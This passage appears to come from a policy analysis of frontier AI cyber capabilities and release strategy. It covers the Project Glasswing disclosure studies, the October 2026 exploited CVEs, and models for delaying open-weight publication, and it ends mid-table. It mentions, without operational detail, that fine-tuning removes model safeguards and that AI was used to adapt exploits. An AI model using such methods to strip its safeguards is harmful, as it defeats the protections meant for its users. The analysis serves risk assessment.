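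About 3% of the most worrying sequences still got through, and the 97% applies only to orders that go to companies using the updated software. If 80% of orders went to those companies (an invented figure) and buyers chose companies at random, the software would catch about 78% of such sequences. It would catch fewer if buyers looked for a company that doesn't screen. The 97% also depends on computer predictions of which proteins would work and on the design tools the researchers tried. Newer tools may produce sequences that the updated software doesn't recognize.

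The researchers also left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper, because data that helps someone improve a screening program could help someone else evade it. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, reviews requests for the withheld material and grants different levels of access depending on who is asking and why. This is more restrictive than ordinary software disclosure, where finders usually publish everything eventually. The added restriction is reasonable here because a method for disguising sequences could still work against weaker programs long after the best ones have improved.

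### How much credit repairs deserve

A repair lowers risk only for systems that have installed it, and only from attacks that need the repaired flaw. It does little about flaws that nobody has found. In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5-Cyber built 24 exploits of one type, and GPT-6 Cyber built 948. A defender who used the earlier model and repaired everything it found would have left hundreds of flaws for an attacker with the later model.

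The value of a repair also depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs only one flaw and has a 1% chance of finding any given one.

| Flaws at the start | Attacker's chance before repairs | Flaws after repairing 70% | Attacker's chance after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 6 | 6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 300 | 95% |

Fixing the same share of weaknesses cuts an attacker's chance of success by about two thirds in a small, well-kept program but barely changes it in a large, neglected one. A developer that lowers its risk estimate in proportion to the number of patches will therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of patching old, complicated software, at least until the work is nearly finished.

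Some defenses protect against flaws that nobody has found. Linux's maintainers have started to delete old drivers that almost nobody uses, and one developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of networking code. Deleting code removes every flaw in it, including the unknown ones. Programmers can also rewrite old software in languages that prevent common memory errors, and a hospital can require a second login step or separate its scanners from its office network. An AI developer can count these measures as protection against more than the known flaws, once somebody has checked that they are in place.

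## What the head starts of 2026 achieved

By November 2026, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing for seven months, long enough for an outsider to study the results. These defenders disclosed many more flaws than before. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the model, and nobody has shown that attackers did less damage.

### Mosk's comparison of companies with and without access

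*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares companies that had early access with companies that could not get it. Mosk's main source is the public CVE list, which gives each disclosed flaw an identifier and a date. He collected about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 and matched each to the companies whose products it affected.

The 13 companies with access are Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them mainly with 267 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025. Adding the nine Russian companies he could use, which had published only ten flaws in the period, did not change the result.

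His method, difference-in-differences, asks how much more one group changed than the other. Using the six months before the launch and the six months after it, he estimated:

log(1 + *N*) = company effect + month effect + *β* × access

*N* is the number of a company's flaws published in a month. The company effect accounts for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for anything that raises every company's count at once. Access is 1 once a company has Mythos Preview and 0 before that.

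Mosk's estimate of *β* is 0.784. Since exp(0.784) is about 2.2, the companies with access disclosed roughly 120% more flaws than they would have if their disclosures had changed in proportion to those of the Chinese companies. That is about 36 extra flaws a month for a company that used to publish 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

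Mosk repeated the estimate in several ways:

| Version | Extra disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 120% |
| A method that gives large companies more weight | 210% |
| Allowing the companies with access their own trend since January 2024 | 99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology companies Mosk picked by name | 90% |
| Allowing for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese companies as the comparison, up to May 2026 | 40% |
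| Pretending that the launch came a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is reassuring because it shows no large rise in 2025, before the model existed. A method that found one would be unreliable. The 40% figure is the least favorable to Glasswing because it covers only the first two months after the launch, and the largest increases came later. It stops there because some of the 26 companies may have joined the program in June.

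### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

Chinese companies are a clean comparison group because they could not have joined Glasswing. But they also couldn't use the other American models available to the Glasswing companies, including GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. Mosk's main estimate may therefore include the effect of those models and of the money companies spent on using them.

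Part of the rise also began too early to be due to Mythos Preview. Mosk finds that disclosures at the Glasswing companies were already about 57% higher from February, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Opus 4.6 a notable jump in cyber ability. Some of the increase in disclosures may still be due to Mythos Preview, since launch partners were using it by March.

Chinese law could also have distorted Mosk's comparison, because it requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. But the number of flaws that Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month after the launch, so the comparison probably still holds.

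The records of who found each flaw are harder to reconcile with a large effect from Mythos Preview. On average, a company with access went from about 29 published flaws a month to about 116, with Microsoft and Google accounting for much of the increase. These are simple averages, with no comparison group:

| Who found the flaw | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | 4 | 32 |
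| Outside researchers | 18 | 54 |
| No named finder | 7 | 30 |

The eightfold rise in the first row is the best evidence that Mythos Preview helped. But outside researchers account for more of the increase, and most of their extra finds came from individuals with no listed employer, who did not have the model but may have been using other AI tools.

Epoch AI's June review found that Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The finding is based on about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and the 90% range for the lead over the trend is 3 to 13 months. Some skeptics who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

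Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, the skill that Mosk's counts mostly reflect. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing members also had large usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's main advantages in this work are that it usually raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, so people spend less time checking its findings.

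Companies outside the original group also began to find more flaws. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, found 28 a month before the launch and 719 a month between June and September. It may have been one of the unnamed organizations that joined in June, or it may have used other models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

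Strong models and a large budget together probably roughly doubled disclosures at these companies. Mythos Preview accounts for part of the increase, but Mosk's data can't show how much.

### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but not fewer

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. Mosk finds that this share then fell by about two thirds compared with Chinese companies. This sounds as if customers had become much safer, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, the companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. With round numbers for total disclosures, the effect looks like this:

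| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 400 | 800 |
| Exploited within three months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Share exploited | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The exploited share of published flaws halves because the companies have published 400 more flaws that nobody is attacking. Their customers face as many exploited flaws as before. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established."

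The way people find flaws also lowers the share. Companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack that uses it, whereas a model reading code mostly finds flaws that attackers aren't using. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk sees no fall yet, but it may be too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used that summer. The companies also disclose only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

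A constant number would still be good news if attacks would otherwise have increased. Mosk compared the counts with those of the 26 non-Chinese companies and found no significant difference, but his figures are too imprecise to rule out anything smaller than a doubling of attacks. They also cover only flaws published up to May 2026, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so they can't show how well the early repairs worked once attackers had a comparable open model.

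Mosk's figures leave out some attacks because they come from two catalogs that list a flaw only after somebody has noticed and reported an attack. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first report typically came 175 days after the flaw was published, compared with the same day for Glasswing products, so a three-month window misses most Chinese cases. The window contains only eight Chinese cases, compared with 59 for the Glasswing companies. The Glasswing companies' own security teams also detect some of the attacks, so a change in how closely they watch could look like a change in attacks.

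The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with the non-Chinese companies, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had not yet made more use of these flaws, but they had more ready-made exploits available, which is worrying for customers who patch slowly.

### From a published fix to a protected user

The extra discoveries don't seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys them from researchers and passes them to vendors. Vendors with access took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organizations that package Linux for users still fixed the typical Glasswing flaw within a day of its publication.

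These measurements cover only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they exclude delays on flaws still waiting for repair. Mosk estimated that the 13 companies published about 470 extra flaws a month. Glasswing's wider membership had reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, so the backlog of unrepaired flaws could have been large.

Mosk also has no data on whether customers installed the fixes, and his method can't measure the benefit to organizations that mainly use software. JPMorganChase was a launch partner but published no flaws in the whole period, so the results leave out anything the bank gained from Mythos Preview. They would also leave out any benefit to a hospital or water company with early access.

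### Where outside researchers went

Many researchers earn rewards by finding flaws in other companies' software. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Relative to their earlier records, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch than one who had never worked on it. That researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code, and was just as likely to remain active.

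Mosk concludes that the companies' AI-assisted teams had made their own code less rewarding to search, so some outsiders moved to code the model had not reached. If so, early access indirectly helps companies that don't have it. But the effect is small. Even researchers who had specialized in Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have begun in 2025. Outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers with no credits in 2024, who may have pushed out the established researchers as much as the companies' own teams did.

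### The flaws and attacks of October 2026

In October so many serious flaws became public within a few days that some people called the month "Black October." Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that the incidents differed widely in nature and scale, and that a newly disclosed flaw doesn't mean an attack has occurred. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security firm Hacktron, records what had happened with the main flaws by the end of the month. In the table, "named partner" means one of Glasswing's launch partners, since Anthropic has not named most of the later members.

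| Software | Fixed | Attacks | Role of AI | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts and 24 firewalls taken over | Two teams found the flaws with AI | Found through an OpenAI program |
| Brotli, a compression tool used in Node.js | 21 October | On the US government's list of exploited flaws, with few details | Not established | Google, its maker, is a named partner |
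| Plex Media Server | Early August | Attackers installed malware | Not established | Not a named partner |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts, including against Alpine Linux | Not established | Not a named partner |
| GitLab, later flaw | 21 October | None reported | Not established | Not a named partner |
| eMudhra, which issues website certificates | Weak keys blocked 17 October | No malicious use confirmed | Not established | Not a named partner |

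The PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, are the best-documented case. About 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that the firm Calif found them with OpenAI's models as part of Patch the Planet, and that Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made one work.

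Technical details leaked before the patch was ready, and OpenAI drew more attention to the problem by announcing that it had found critical flaws in PHP. Volunteers did much of the repair work under this pressure. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the details. The attacker may have found the flaws independently, in which case the defenders had found them only just in time, or the details may have leaked from the people preparing the fix, which would mean that the disclosure process helped the attacker.

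CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) reports that Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Few seem to have succeeded, because an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. But a fix was harder to get for some users than for others. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that PHP provided repaired source code for some older versions but no official release, and that one PHP package for Red Hat's version of Linux still had no fix a day later.

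The clearest damage was to firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. Hacktron cites a Dream Research report that attackers had taken full control of 24 of these firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks was a Glasswing launch partner with more than six months of access to Mythos Preview, but its customers were still exposed through a component that others maintain. A head start for one company may not protect its products if nobody has checked and repaired the software inside them.

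Nobody has shown that open models played a part. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hacktron tested whether AI models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models succeeded within hours, while the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow.

Some of the other attacks were less dramatic than the month's nickname suggests. Plex had fixed its flaws in early August, so people who had waited more than two months to update were still vulnerable in October, whatever tools the attackers used. Hacktron's *October’s Critical CVEs, Two Weeks On* describes an attempted attack through the Brotli flaw that failed in all 50 laboratory replays.

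### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before these events, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He cited the lack of reported harm from GLM-5.3, a model he considered comparable.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by this argument but was nervous about it. He expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

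Some critics had told Lambert that people working on frontier AI never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin has answered similar complaints from others. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he says he is "50/50" on that question. In *AI #192*, published a day before Lambert's post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says there had been no major damage so far. He thinks this is because security testers carried out most of the important hacks, and he doesn't expect defenders' reprieve to last.

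Lambert's evidence comes from September and October, but his claim is about April. Between those dates, the companies with access published thousands of flaws, usually with fixes. An open version of Mythos released in April could have been used against software with many more unrepaired flaws. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release could therefore mean that the head start worked.

They could also mean that attackers face other obstacles. Lambert cites Epoch's Firefox exploit, which works only if the attacker can get someone to visit a malicious website. If such obstacles would have held attackers back in April too, the head start made less difference. Hacktron's test suggests another explanation, which is that open models still lacked some of the skills that made Mythos Preview dangerous.

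### What a developer could credit

A developer planning a similar program could reasonably expect large software companies to find about twice as many flaws as before if it gives them a strong model and enough money to use it. It shouldn't assume the same for water companies, because nobody has measured the result there.

Estimating how much the extra discoveries lower risk requires assuming what share of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used, which Mosk's data can't show. If the share was one in 100, finding the 470 extra flaws a month would eventually prevent about five exploited flaws a month, which is a lot compared with the 6.5 that the companies had. If it was one in 1,000, finding them would prevent about one every two months. The counts so far are consistent with both.

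When the developer credits installed repairs, it should check the whole product, not only the partner's own code. A fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit isn't a reason to lower its estimate. A fall in the number of zero-days in Glasswing products would be a much better reason, especially if it continued through months when attackers had models such as GLM-5.3. Mosk could check for this by extending his counts beyond May 2026, but he would need a new comparison group, because many of the 26 non-Chinese companies may have had access by then.

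## Delaying the release of open weights

Because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview as a hosted model, it could widen access through Project Glasswing in stages and could have narrowed it again if something had gone wrong. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights makes the same kind of forecast about defenders, but it cannot reverse the release if the forecast is wrong, so the delay before publication is its last chance to reconsider.

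### Why a wrong forecast costs more

Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm a month until hospitals install a repair, and none afterwards. The developer expects the repair after three months, so it accepts 30 units of harm, but the repair takes a year. If the developer only hosts the model, it can notice the problem and withdraw the model after four months, limiting the harm to 40 units. If it has published the weights, the harm will reach 120 units because it can't withdraw them.

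Open weights have "no undo button," as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy and share them indefinitely. License terms are hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Attackers can undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users who fine-tune a model can also weaken its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. A developer therefore can't assume that its safeguards will survive even among honest users.

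Old weights can also become more dangerous as people build better tools around them. A company that hosts its model can respond by tightening its controls, but a developer that has published the weights can only warn people.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile when a choice can't be reversed and useful information is coming, even if acting now would probably turn out well. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 10 units of benefit every six months for two years, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing would also cause 100 units of harm. The developer can publish now, or test for six months and publish only if it finds no danger.

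| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 |
| Wait, if testing always reveals a real danger | 24 |
| Wait, if testing reveals a real danger half the time | 17 |
| Wait, if testing reveals nothing | 10 |
| Publish now, if the developer could recall the weights after six months | 29 |

Publishing now is worth 40 units of benefit minus 20 of expected harm. Waiting gives up 10 units of benefit but can avoid the harm, so it is the better choice if testing would reveal a real danger more than about 71% of the time. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the developer could recall a dangerous model after it had done 25 units of harm. Publishing now would then be best, because the developer could learn from real use and still avoid most of the harm. Since open weights can't be recalled, the developer has to learn what it can before release.

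The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster occurs, some of the sectors that adopted the technology can't go back. Before then, a planner acting for society should let a sector adopt it only if:

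Current gain from adopting > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck)

Here *μ* is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would occur if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't go back to the old technology. The lasting loss includes the damage and the output the sector would have had with the old technology. For published weights, *η* is close to 1.

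Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident. If the belief was *μ* at the start, then after *t* quiet years it is:

*μ* × exp(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ* + *μ* × exp(−*λt*))

In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, which would occur after 20 years on average, and a 50% chance that a sector will be stuck. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

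In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its future benefits are so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When damage is small compared with output, however, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner, but still gradually.

These periods are too long to apply to a single AI model, which may be obsolete within two years. The formula is more useful for judging how much can be learned from a quiet period. If a danger would take 20 years on average to appear, six months without trouble lowers a 20% belief that it exists only to 19.6%. If it would appear after three months on average, the same six months lowers the belief to about 3%. A developer that cites a quiet six months should explain why the danger would have appeared in that time.

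Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. Commey describes how this can happen with open weights: a company may publish a model to set a technical standard or undercut a competitor, while the misuse harms other people. He adds that the company can also release too late, because hosted access protects its subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

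### When people can learn only by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology. The economist Joshua Gans challenges this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms by using AI in the real world, delaying adoption also delays their discovery, which generally favors faster adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

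Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest that this learning could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. His argument applies best to hosted access, which a provider can withdraw after learning something bad, and is much weaker for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them once they are published. A developer can follow both papers reasonably well by offering hosted access early, to learn from it, and publishing the weights later.

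### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019, but released only a version about 8% as large. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

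OpenAI had not planned a delay of any particular length, and initially said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reports that in May OpenAI switched to staged release, publishing larger and larger versions. It published one with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Synced (2019) reports that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

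OpenAI used the delay for research. In May it began sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version was already public, so OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model.

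Comparing each version with the last is a sensible way to estimate marginal risk, but it can obscure the total added risk. The final step added 0.19 points, while the two steps together added 0.84. A developer that releases a series of models could find every step acceptable and still end up publishing a model it would have rejected at the start.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda for those ideologies. They might not have discovered this with only hosted access to the unmodified model, because the test required fine-tuning.

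OpenAI also built a detector for GPT-2's text. In August, it had estimated that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate for real use. Existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s, and fine-tuning the language model lowered their accuracy further. OpenAI's final detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to work alone, but published it to help researchers, knowing that attackers could study it to avoid detection.

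OpenAI released GPT-2 before the main technical defense was good enough. By then, it had found no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Larger models were public by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

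People disagreed about the decision from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that withholding the model was justified because fake media had never been so easy to generate. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had done it and warned that hinting at dangers without evidence carried risks. The later research partnerships partly answered that objection by letting outsiders test the model.

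*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes delaying a model's release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It recommends that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral party choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

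The GPT-2 release shows that a company can delay releasing weights for months and learn something useful. It is weak evidence that delay prevents harm, because GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous and nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February.

### Delays since GPT-2

Few developers have waited nearly as long. The table gives the time from each model's announcement to the day anyone could get the weights. For Stable Diffusion, the time is counted from its first hosted release.

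| Model | Developer | Announced or first hosted | Time until weights were available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | OpenAI | February 2019 | 264 days |
| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI | 2022 | 12 days, through a leak |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | Same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Same day |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | Same day |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 11 days |

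Stability AI had planned to offer Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as a hosted model before publishing its weights. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses the leak of those weights to show that a staged release needs protection against theft. Solaiman also notes that there is no standard period for a staged release, and that substantial research into a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, which makes eleven or twelve days too short for most of it.

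A developer that publishes weights on the day it announces a model may have tested them beforehand. Commey notes that OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss under adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model to be harmful, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. Such tests help the developer decide whether to publish, but they give a hospital no time to prepare if it first hears of the model when attackers can already download it.

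Moonshot's 11-day delay in releasing Kimi K3's weights did not give defenders a head start either, because the company opened hosted access to everyone immediately. Z.ai came closer by giving GLM-5.3 to security partners first, but that delay lasted only a few weeks.

When people can use the weights also depends on their hardware, not just on the length of the delay. The smaller version of gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so many people could run it immediately, while Kimi K3 needs far more hardware. DeepSeek published six smaller models along with R1. Commey therefore suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and when a particular group can use it. His five cases are those in the table apart from Stable Diffusion. He chose them to illustrate different kinds of release, so they can't show how long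 developers typically wait.

### What closed use can and cannot reveal

During a delay, a developer can offer hosted access and learn what kinds of misuse people attempt, which safeguards fail, and what rare flaws the model has. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 100,000 conversations. A team that tests 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 10 million conversations would produce about 100 cases. The developer can also learn how much customers need the weights themselves. If most are satisfied with the hosted service, publishing the weights may bring less benefit than the developer expected. If many are hospitals that can't send patient records outside the hospital, publishing may bring more.

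Hosted use reveals much less about what people would do with the weights. A criminal who knows that the provider monitors requests may wait for a model he can run privately, so a low count of misuse on the hosted service may not mean that few people want to misuse the model. The developer also can't observe from hosted use how the model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards or trained it on new data.

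In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, *λ* is zero during the delay for any harm that requires modified weights. However long the developer waits, the absence of that harm should not lower its estimate of the risk at all. A year of hosted access without incident is good evidence about casual misuse of the safeguarded model, but a developer makes a basic mistake if it treats that year as evidence about modified copies.

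To test how the model could be modified, the developer can fine-tune it in-house or give the weights to trusted researchers, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. These tests are more useful than waiting, but their results depend on the testers' skill, data and budget, and they can't cover methods invented later. If the testers fail to make the model dangerous, the developer has learned that this is hard to do with current methods, so the risk is lower but not gone.

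Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open models are safe. The warning applies to new models with abilities that earlier ones lacked. It is too strong if it means that experience is no evidence at all, because years of wide use without a disaster are some evidence about the safety of those particular models.

### Commey's comparison of four policies

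Commey compares the total benefits and harms of four ways to release a model that already exists:

| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the model hosted or restricted permanently |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes weights with safeguards |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes weights with safeguards immediately |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes weights with few safeguards immediately |

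He distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can find a substitute or remove the safeguards, from opportunistic ones. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get, so default safeguards may still stop many of them. Defenders include the many maintainers and organizations that would not be selected for early access.

Delay helps only if it keeps the model from people who would do harm and have no substitute. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, while defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, about 39% of sophisticated attackers would still lack one, compared with 50% of defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it immediately would therefore increase defenders' expected capability at the one-year mark more than sophisticated attackers'. Opportunistic attackers may gain even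 more than defenders, because almost none of them would have found a substitute by then.

The result reverses if defenders already have good alternatives. In another of Commey's examples, attackers take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders take eight months. Publication then adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after one year. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

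### When faster substitutes favor release

The faster sophisticated attackers can find a substitute, the less harm the developer prevents by restricting its own model. In a simplified version of Commey's calculation, the share of these attackers' harm that would happen even under permanent restriction is:

Share that happens anyway = *s* / (*s* + *ρ*)

Here *s* is the yearly rate at which they find a substitute, and *ρ* is the discount rate for future harm and benefit, which Commey sets at 0.35. Suppose these attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start. Suppose the other effects of publication, including gains for defenders, misuse by opportunistic attackers and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights, add up to a net benefit of 40 units. Publication is then better if restriction would prevent less than 40 units of harm, which happens when these attackers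 take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute.

If the other effects are worth only 20 units, publication is the better choice only if attackers would find a substitute within about 8.6 months on average. If the other effects are harmful overall, permanent restriction is better however quickly substitutes arrive. So a developer can't justify publication just by showing that sophisticated attackers will soon have an equivalent. It also has to show that the benefits of publication outweigh the damage done by everyone else who gets the model.

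Commey suggests this could happen if many independent defenders find and fix problems that a small selected group would miss, or if they put the model to use quickly. He also tests a case in which defenders and attackers both need time to make use of published weights. In his baseline case, immediate publication with safeguards beats the defenders-first policy only when defenders are ready before sophisticated attackers.

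### What the 43.6 percent means

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in Commey's full model, so he ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumed values for 13 inputs, including the speed of substitutes and the amount of opportunistic misuse. For each combination, he recorded which policy did best:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% |
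| Defenders first | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

Commey spread the combinations evenly across ranges he had chosen and didn't claim that each was equally likely, so these shares are not probabilities. If a developer knew that its model would attract a lot of opportunistic misuse, most of the combinations wouldn't apply.

He shows how much the ranges matter by repeating the exercise with narrower and wider ones:

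| Policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| The other two policies together | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights do best 33.4% of the time, down from 43.6% with the main ranges, and controlled access does best almost as often. The three columns differ only in the assumptions being tested, so the 43.6% supports publishing weights only if the main ranges are defensible.

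How the shares change within the main ranges is more useful. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes matters less, with controlled access falling from 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Larger benefits from wide access also reduce the share for controlled access, from 31.5% to 6.5%. A developer might therefore learn more by estimating how many casual attackers its safeguards would stop than by refining its estimate of when rivals will catch up.

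Defenders-first sometimes wins by too little to matter. Of the 642 combinations in which it does best, 118 beat the runner-up by less than 0.01 on Commey's welfare scale, while the typical margin across all combinations is 0.227. In some near ties, the best head start lasts only a few days, so the policy is almost the same as immediate publication. At Commey's baseline values, the best head start is 1.72 years, but he warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

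The comparison leaves out the main reason for waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Commey's developer commits to a policy and a publication date at the start, so it can't cancel publication if the first six months bring bad news. The shares therefore exclude the value of that option and may understate the value of delay. Commey also assumes that wider access brings larger benefits in nearly every combination, which favors publication. His results also depend on the value he assumes for a catastrophe.

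### Whether delay helps when rivals publish anyway

A developer that delays can't stop a rival from publishing an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Suppose that an equivalent open model has a constant chance of appearing each month, with an average wait of six months. The time that the developer's own delay keeps the capability out of attackers' hands is then shorter than the delay itself:

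| Planned delay | Average time before anyone can download an equivalent |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months |
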